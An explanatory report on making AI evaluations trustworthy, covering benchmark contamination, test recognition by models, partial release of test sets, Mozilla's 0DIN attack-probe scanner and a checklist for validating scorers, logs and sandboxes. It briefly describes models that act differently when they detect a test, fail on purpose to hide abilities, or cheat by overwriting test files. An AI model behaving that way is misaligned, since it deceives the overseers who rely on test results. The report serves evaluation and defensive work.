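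METR traced almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks to RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. These tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of work elsewhere too. METR therefore suspects the fall simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect a model's time horizon.

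This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so METR had no private tasks of the same kind for comparison. Removing the public tasks removed a whole type of work at which the model excelled, so its horizon would have fallen whether that success came from skill or from contamination. New private tasks of the same type, like the new problems in GSM1k, could help show which it was. Until someone writes them, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of its training data. The fall is also within METR's usual margin of error.

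### Models that recognise a test

A model's test results can be misleading even if it has not learned any of the answers. If it detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users, or worse because it infers that its actions have no consequences. It may also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the chance that a model would score a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Claude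 Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues asked models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not how often models consider the possibility unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that "evaluation awareness" covers several things and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one was measured.

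Keeping questions private is only a partial remedy, because a model may recognise a test from an artificial-looking scenario even if it has never trained on the text. Li and colleagues published their software, which works with any Inspect evaluation, so testers can check how recognisable a test is before they use it. However, the accompanying transcripts are sorted into tests and real use, and could teach future models to tell the two apart if they end up in training data.

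### Publishing part of a test

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists options between fully public and fully private tests, including datasets published without their answers, datasets open only to researchers, and tests whose questions keep changing. Each way of protecting a test limits what outsiders can check.

| Form of release | What outsiders can check | What they can no longer verify |
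|---|---|---|
| Open framework with private items | The code, the method and any sample items | Whether the private items are correct, fair and similar to the samples |
| Delayed disclosure | Items and scoring, after their release | The result until then, and whether anyone saw the items early |
| Access for vetted reviewers | Whatever the reviewers publish | Whether the reviewers were thorough and their conclusions are right |
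| Rotating tests | Old items, if the owner publishes them | Whether the current items are correct and as hard as the old ones |

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is common to offer a public dataset for quick experiments and keep a private one for measuring results. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, publishes its method, results and about 10 to 20 sample grammar questions per language, but never uses the samples for scoring. Readers can see what the questions look like, but they can't check the answers to the scored questions.

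Private questions also give their owner a lot of power. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that the owner alone controls access, updates and scoring. Outsiders might want to know more about an owner because of cases like FrontierMath, whose owner, Epoch AI, disclosed OpenAI's funding only after OpenAI had announced its results on the benchmark, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). Private test sets can be hard to use even when their owners are trustworthy. Abbas and colleagues struggled to get results on them for Inspect Evals because every research team restricted access differently, and they called for one trusted system that everyone could use.

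Cruz and Aji propose delayed disclosure modelled on school science olympiads. Organisers would collect problems in secret and publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file. Companies would commit to one version of each model, and the organisers would run them all with the same software before releasing the problems and code. Anyone could then use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed the problems, though it would not show whether anyone had leaked them. Committing to one version would also stop companies from choosing their best result after many private attempts. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies tested up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing one. But each set of problems works only once, because later models can train on it.

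Vetted reviewers can check private questions and keep them usable for future tests. They might find a wrong answer that no public sample would reveal. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that relying on a trusted third party creates bottlenecks.

Rotating test questions resembles another of Swire's examples, in which the defender fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks. The new questions may soon enter training data if the owner publishes them, and replacing them constantly makes it hard to track progress over several years. If a model's score rises from 60% to 70%, the model may have improved or the new questions may be easier. Testers could tell the difference by repeating some private questions in every round, but each use risks exposing them.

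For some subjects, a program can generate the questions. Its author could publish the program and keep only the random number that determines the next set secret. This comes close to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle, because the secret is small and easy to replace. Angulo and colleagues also recommend publishing the procedure for generating questions, so that others can produce new ones instead of trusting a private set. A company could still train a model on millions of questions from the same program, and a high score would then be weak evidence of ability on any other kind of question.

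### Mozilla's 0DIN scanner

Publishing an attack on AI systems carries a more immediate risk than publishing a test question, because people can use the attack against real products. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, deals with this risk by releasing some of its attacks for free and selling early access to others. It built its vulnerability scanner on NVIDIA's garak. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced the scanner's release under the Apache 2.0 licence with 179 open probes, or prepared attacks, covering 35 families of vulnerability. Mozilla added six more probes from its bug bounty, a programme that pays researchers to report weaknesses. Customers of the paid edition also get nearly 500 probes that Mozilla has not yet made public.

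Mozilla has a good security reason to withhold probes, since attackers could use any that still work. But it also earns money from the delay by selling the undisclosed probes as advance notice of new attacks. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent questions. Here security and competition may both favour secrecy, so Mozilla's decision to withhold the probes doesn't show which reason mattered more.

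A publication deadline would be better evidence. If Mozilla published each probe a fixed time after warning the affected companies, its customers would be paying for a limited head start. Mozilla promises to add probes to the open library as it discloses new vulnerabilities, but its announcement gives no timetable. It argues that keeping its tools private would leave the wider internet weaker. By that reasoning, organisations that can't afford the paid edition are less safe while they wait, though Mozilla's free security assessment for companies may help some of them.

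Users of the free scanner can read its probes and check how it scores replies, but they can't check whether the paid probes work or how many are variations on public ones. The free edition also omits nearly 500 attacks, so a clean result doesn't show how a model would respond to them.

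## Testing a reference implementation before relying on it

Users of a published scanner, filter or evaluation can test the released part before they rely on it, even though they can't inspect what its makers withheld. The nine steps below catch different faults, so passing one is no reason to skip another.

| Step | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the stated purpose and support status | A demonstration or retired example in a real service |
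| 2. Fix the version and check where it came from | Altered files, or results that shift because outside code changed |
| 3. Reproduce the published result | Wrong settings, missing data and copying mistakes |
| 4. Run cases with known answers | A scorer that passes an idle agent or fails a correct solution |
| 5. Compare the scorer with human judgements | A scorer that runs properly but applies a bad rule |
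| 6. Read the logs | Broken tools, unexpected refusals and cheating |
| 7. Test on local languages, users and data | A sound tool that doesn't suit its new setting |
| 8. Test isolation and access rights | A tool or agent that can reach more than it needs |
| 9. Repeat after each update | New faults, and scores that are no longer comparable |

Several of these steps appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for people who run evaluations that somebody else wrote. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, so safety testers have to adapt its advice.

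### Purpose, version and origin

NAAIMES asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. The company in the shop-assistant example wants to know how often its assistant reveals a customer's address. An engineer who has written down that goal has reason to question a scorer that only searches for "I can't share".

She should then read the publisher's description in both the repository and the package registry, because the two may differ, as they did for Anthropic's PostgreSQL server. Even an accurate label can be too broad to help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Inspect Evals as beta software in both version 0.30.0 and *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). That label covers the whole collection, so she can't use it to tell a carefully checked evaluation from a neglected one.

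Fixing the version means recording the exact commit of both the code and the data. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends tying each dataset to a specific commit rather than to a branch such as "main", which can change. NAAIMES adds the model version, the settings and the company that serves the model, because the same model can have different capabilities when served by different companies.

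The engineer can check a tool's origin by comparing its digital fingerprint with the publisher's, although this comparison would not have exposed the malicious releases of LiteLLM. She should also find out whether the tool includes code copied from elsewhere. Inspect Evals requires contributors to credit such code, so users can look up faults reported in the original.

### Reproducing the published result

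The engineer should first run the tool with the same model, data and settings that its authors used, starting with a few items to catch obvious failures. If her score differs from theirs, she has to decide whether the difference is due to chance.

Abbas and colleagues allow a gap of 5% from the reference score, which contributors often check on 10 to 20% of the data, or on as much as $100 will buy. Whether such a check can work depends on the number of items. For a model with accuracy p on n items, the 95% confidence interval extends in each direction by about

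1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 70% accuracy and 100 items, that is 1.96 × √(0.21 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. A score of 70% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 61 to 79%, which is too wide a range to confirm a match within 5 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes

n = 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05² ≈ 323 items

Even 323 items are enough only if the new score exactly matches the reference score, because any difference pushes one end of the interval past the limit.

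Used as a pass mark on 100 items, the 5% rule would reject some correct copies of a test and accept some faulty ones. If the model's true accuracy on the test is 70%, a perfect copy would score below 65% or above 75%, and so fail, about 23% of the time. A faulty copy that lowered the true accuracy to 60% would still pass about 18% of the time.

These figures hold if the items are a random sample, the model tries each one once, one result doesn't affect another and the reference score is exact. They also depend on reading "5%" as percentage points, which Abbas and colleagues do not specify. If they mean 5% of the reference score, the limit is 3.5 points and the check needs 659 items. If the reference score itself comes from a different random sample of 100 items, the interval for the difference grows to about 12.7 points either way. If the reference score covers all 500 items in a dataset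 and the engineer reruns 100 of them, her interval shrinks slightly, to about 8 points either way, provided the model answers consistently.

A fault that affects few items is harder to catch. If it affects a share q of them, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none is

(1 − q)^n

If 1% of the items in a dataset have a fault, the chance that a random sample of 100 items contains none of the faulty ones is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This formula assumes that the dataset is much larger than the sample.

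| Items run | 95% interval around a score of 70% | Chance of missing a fault in 1% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | 82% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 37% |
| 323 | ±5 points | 4% |
| 500 | ±4 points | 0.7% |

Even if the sample contains the faulty item, people may not notice it. One wrong mark in 100 changes the average by one point, which is too small to trigger the 5% rule, so somebody has to read that item's log to find the error.

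Inspect Evals later suggested an even smaller budget. Its *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, calls for running the whole dataset or spending $5 on computing per model, whichever is cheaper. If $5 covers fewer than 20 items, the agent must tell the user that the budget is too small. A 20-item run is enough to discover that a program crashes, but its margin of error, 20 points either way, is too wide to confirm a score.

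Running the same items repeatedly helps less than adding new ones. The variance of the average score is roughly

(V + E/K) / n

where V is the variation between items, E is the average variation between attempts at the same item, and K is the number of attempts. Suppose that V is 0.15 and E is 0.06. Five attempts at each of 100 items would narrow the interval from 9.0 points to 7.9, while one attempt at each of 500 items would cost about the same and narrow it to 4.0. Abbas and colleagues use the same reasoning to find the point at which further attempts stop being worth the money.

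Running each task several times shows whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models in which researchers ran each task five times. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

If the engineer only needs to compare two scorers, she can run both on the same saved replies. Abbas and colleagues use this paired method to compare models, and it also works for two versions of a scorer. For each reply, she subtracts the reference scorer's mark from the copy's. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of replies.

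Suppose the scorers disagree on 4 of 100 replies. The copy fails three that the reference passed and passes one that the reference failed. The copy's pass rate is therefore 2 points lower, with an interval of about 3.9 points either way. Reading the four disputed replies can also show which scorer is right. Because both scorers grade the same replies, this method can't detect differences in prompts or model settings. Checking those requires a fresh run.

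However large the sample, matching a faulty reference only reproduces its fault, as a faithful copy of the student's scorer would.

### Cases with known answers

To find faults in the reference implementation, the engineer needs test cases whose correct results she can work out without it. For the shop-assistant test, she could write a plain refusal, a plain leak, a polite refusal followed by an address, and an empty reply. She can then run the scorer on these replies without paying to run a model.

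Checking an agent evaluation requires at least two dummy agents. One does nothing, and should fail wherever the task calls for action. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* asks authors to work out what such an agent or random guessing would score. The idle agent's 38% on τ-bench would have been an immediate warning. The other agent submits a correct solution to every task and should get full marks. If it doesn't, either the scorer rejects correct work or the test environment is broken. Inspect Evals recommends including such a "gold solver" with each evaluation. An adopter could add a third agent that tries to cheat, for instance by overwriting the test files.

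The same method works for other safety tools. Before using a fairness script, a bank could run it on a small table of invented applicants and compare the output with results calculated by hand. The earlier lending example, in which two gaps cancel out, would make a good first table.

A programmer can test statistical code on simulated data for which she already knows the right answer. She could simulate a model with a known time horizon, give its successes and failures to METR's fitting program and check whether the program recovers that horizon. Testing a simulated model with a horizon near the limit of the task suite would probably have exposed the penalty term's effect on the estimate.

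### Human judgements

Known cases test only for problems somebody has thought of. To find others, people should mark a random sample of real replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts, then compare their marks with the scorer's. NAAIMES recommends this comparison for automated scoring, including by a language model, and Inspect Evals suggests starting with 50 to 100 human labels. It warns that ordinary error bars don't show whether a model's judgements differ from those of human experts.

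Overall agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. In the shop-assistant example, a sample of 100 replies would contain about 15 leaks, and the student's scorer would catch about 5 of them. It would agree with human markers on 90 replies but miss two-thirds of the leaks. A scorer that passed every reply would still agree with the markers on 85. The engineer should therefore count missed leaks and false alarms separately.

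Fifteen leaks are too few for a precise estimate. If the scorer caught 5 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate would be about 15% to 58%. That is enough to reject the scorer but not to correct its old results accurately.

Human markers can also misread the rule or disagree with each other, so at least two of them should mark some of the same replies. If they often disagree, the company needs a clearer definition of a leak before it can test any scorer.

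### Silent failures in the logs

NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs and odd results. They should also read a random selection of passes, since the student's mistake was among the passes.

AI tools can search more logs than people have time to read. Inspect Evals provides scanners that look for network failures, correct answers in the wrong format, refusals on safety grounds and successes an agent achieved by cheating. The user decides whether each finding invalidates a success or a failure. Inspect Evals advises scanning at least 100 samples where possible and warns that the scanners may miss subtler problems. NAAIMES wants evaluators to check such scanners against human labels, as they would any other automated judge.

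The engineer should also find out what the program does when something breaks. Inspect Evals tells authors to let most errors stop the program. She can check whether it stops by disconnecting the judging model during a run. If the scorer records the unmarked replies as passes, the final percentage is unreliable. For a guardrail, the equivalent test is to switch off its classifier and see whether messages go through unfiltered.

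### Local languages, users and data

The earlier steps establish whether a tool works as its authors claim, but the adopter's setting may differ from theirs. A company that serves Swahili speakers needs test messages written by native speakers, since translated English examples will miss local slang and insults. It also needs harmless test messages, because a filter that blocks everything would catch every harmful message.

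If a filter misses none of 60 harmful messages, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 5%. With no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 messages. Adopters who substitute a different judging model should also retest it, because AI-Infra-Guard's false alarms varied greatly with the choice of model.

The whole product needs testing as well as the model. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK cross-government framework, distinguishes evaluating the model from testing the complete system, including its data flows and user interface. A guardrail may detect every dangerous message in a test file and still fail in the product because it receives only the first 500 characters of each message.

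NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing tests to suit a particular organisation, starting from its goals. NIST published it as a draft in August 2026, with comments due by 6 October.

### Isolation and access rights

A safety test may run code that a model has just written, so the adopter has to assume some of it will misbehave. Inspect Evals recommends running tools without administrator rights by default. The UK institute's Engineering Playbook advises matching the strength of isolation to the risk of the work.

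US agencies published more detailed advice in October 2026, as ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test powerful AI agents. The agencies advise operators to give agents only the access they need, restrict network connections to an approved list and test their own controls by attacking them before relying on them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that, after an incident, operators should confirm that containment works before agents resume.

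A smaller organisation can apply the same idea in an afternoon. An engineer working inside the test environment tries to open a website not on the approved list, read a file she has planted outside the permitted folder, and find the company's access keys. Each attempt should fail and leave a record. Trying to read the planted file would have been a useful test of Anthropic's Git server.

Simple attempts can miss a cleverer attack, so the adopter should also limit access outside the tool, as Datadog advised for the PostgreSQL server.

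### After an update

An update can introduce a fault or make new scores incomparable with old ones. Inspect Evals asks contributors to raise an evaluation's version number if a change could affect its results. Adopters should watch that number. They also need to recheck the evaluation when they change the judging model, a dependency or the company that serves the model, because the version number doesn't reflect these changes. The owner of a private fork also has to follow the original project's issues and releases.

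Repeating every test by hand would discourage people from updating. The engineer can save her known cases and human-marked replies, then have a program run the new scorer on them. If a verdict changes, she reads the reply and decides whether the new scorer is better. She should then rescore the old logs or start a new series of results.

### What publishers can do

Publishers can make most of these checks easier. A maturity label is more useful if it applies to one evaluation and describes the evidence behind it, such as "two people checked this scorer against 100 English replies". An adopter who works in Swahili would then know that the scorer still needed to be tested on Swahili replies.

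Safe defaults protect users who don't read the documentation. A demonstration server can accept connections only from the user's own computer, and a scorer can stop when its judging model fails. The choice is harder for a guardrail's publisher, because blocking all messages during a fault may cut off people who need help. The publisher should at least make the default visible and include a warning that appears whenever the filter is not working.

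Authors should publish their test results and known limits alongside the code. The Inspect Evals methodology guide calls for a comparison with earlier results, an account of any departures from the original method and a list of known problems. It also recommends logging design decisions and the reasons for them. A reader who finds an odd rule could then check whether the author chose it deliberately.

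A conformance test would let people check their own versions of the scorer. The student could publish 50 replies with the correct verdict for each, including polite refusals that reveal an address. People should decide those verdicts independently of her scorer, because a test based on its output would reject every version that corrected her mistake.

Publishers also need a private address for security reports and someone responsible for answering them. When support ends, they should announce the date in both the package registry and the repository, mark the package as deprecated and release any fixes already written, which Anthropic did not do for its PostgreSQL server.

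### What standards and laws require

Few of these practices are compulsory. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets conditions for evaluations submitted to the UK AI Security Institute's suite. Contributors must provide automatic scoring, tests for any custom scorer or tool, and a log in which a model or a person completes at least one item. They must also read a leading model's logs for errors that could lower its score. The standard only recommends expert advice and a complete automated test run.

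These checks guard mainly against underestimating a model. Black and colleagues do not require a test with an idle agent or a comparison with human markers, either of which could reveal undeserved passes. The standard dates from 2024, and its public version still uses the institute's former name. Inspect Evals followed the standard when it accepted new evaluations. It now offers its own best-practice guide and checklist to authors for reviewing their own work, but no longer enforces them.

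NIST's guidance, AI 800-2, is voluntary and was still a draft when NAAIMES cited it in July 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers supported its recommendation to release transcripts but wanted NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

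The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it concerns security rather than the accuracy of measurements. It creates a category of "open-source software steward" for organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The Act exempts stewards from fines but requires them to have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop, and severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for its development.

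A company that sells a product containing open-source code has heavier duties. It must choose the components with due care and report any vulnerability it finds in one to whoever maintains that component. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, while the article on stewards and most other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

A firm that sells a chatbot in the EU would probably have to check the security of any open guardrail it includes. The doctoral student would probably not count as a steward, because the category covers organisations, not individuals. The mistake in her scorer would also not be a security vulnerability, so the Act would not require anyone to correct it.

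The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing the problem of wrong scores. As NAAIMES points out, its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid, both within the test and in real conditions. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign are responsible for the evaluations they use, even those written by others.

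### Who should pay for the testing

The best argument for making a tool's authors test it is that they need to do so only once. If a thorough check takes 40 hours and 50 organisations adopt the tool, separate checks would take 2,000 hours in total. Authors also know which strange rules are deliberate. The government testers who each rechecked Inspect Evals were doing work that one well-funded maintainer could have done for all of them.

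The person who wrote a reference implementation may be a student who gains almost nothing when a company adopts her code. If publishing an evaluation obliged her to make it reliable enough for release decisions, she might keep it private. Thorough checks discouraged contributors to Inspect Evals. Her tests are also likely to reflect her misunderstandings, and she can't test on data or networks she has never seen.

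Adopters benefit from the tool and know how they will use it. They can also match the checking to the decision, taking an hour before a classroom exercise and several weeks before releasing a model to millions of people. But small organisations may have neither the money nor the staff for this, and NAAIMES does not specify which steps they should take first. Testing the tool on known cases and reading 50 random replies are good candidates, because they take a few hours and either would very probably have revealed the fault in the student's scorer.

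The Cyber Resilience Act puts heavier duties on companies that sell products than on organisations that support free software. A similar division would suit evaluations. Authors would test whatever is the same for every user, such as the scorer's results on known cases, and state what they had not tested. Adopters would test their own data, settings and access controls. If an author can't afford the shared tests, the companies and governments that rely on the tool should pay for them, since they would otherwise have to do the work themselves.

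Organisations could also publish their checks. Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of trusted evaluation logs that records where each log came from, so that organisations don't have to keep rerunning the same tests. A mistake in that database would affect everyone who used it, so for important decisions some organisations should still write their own test cases and mark newly generated replies.
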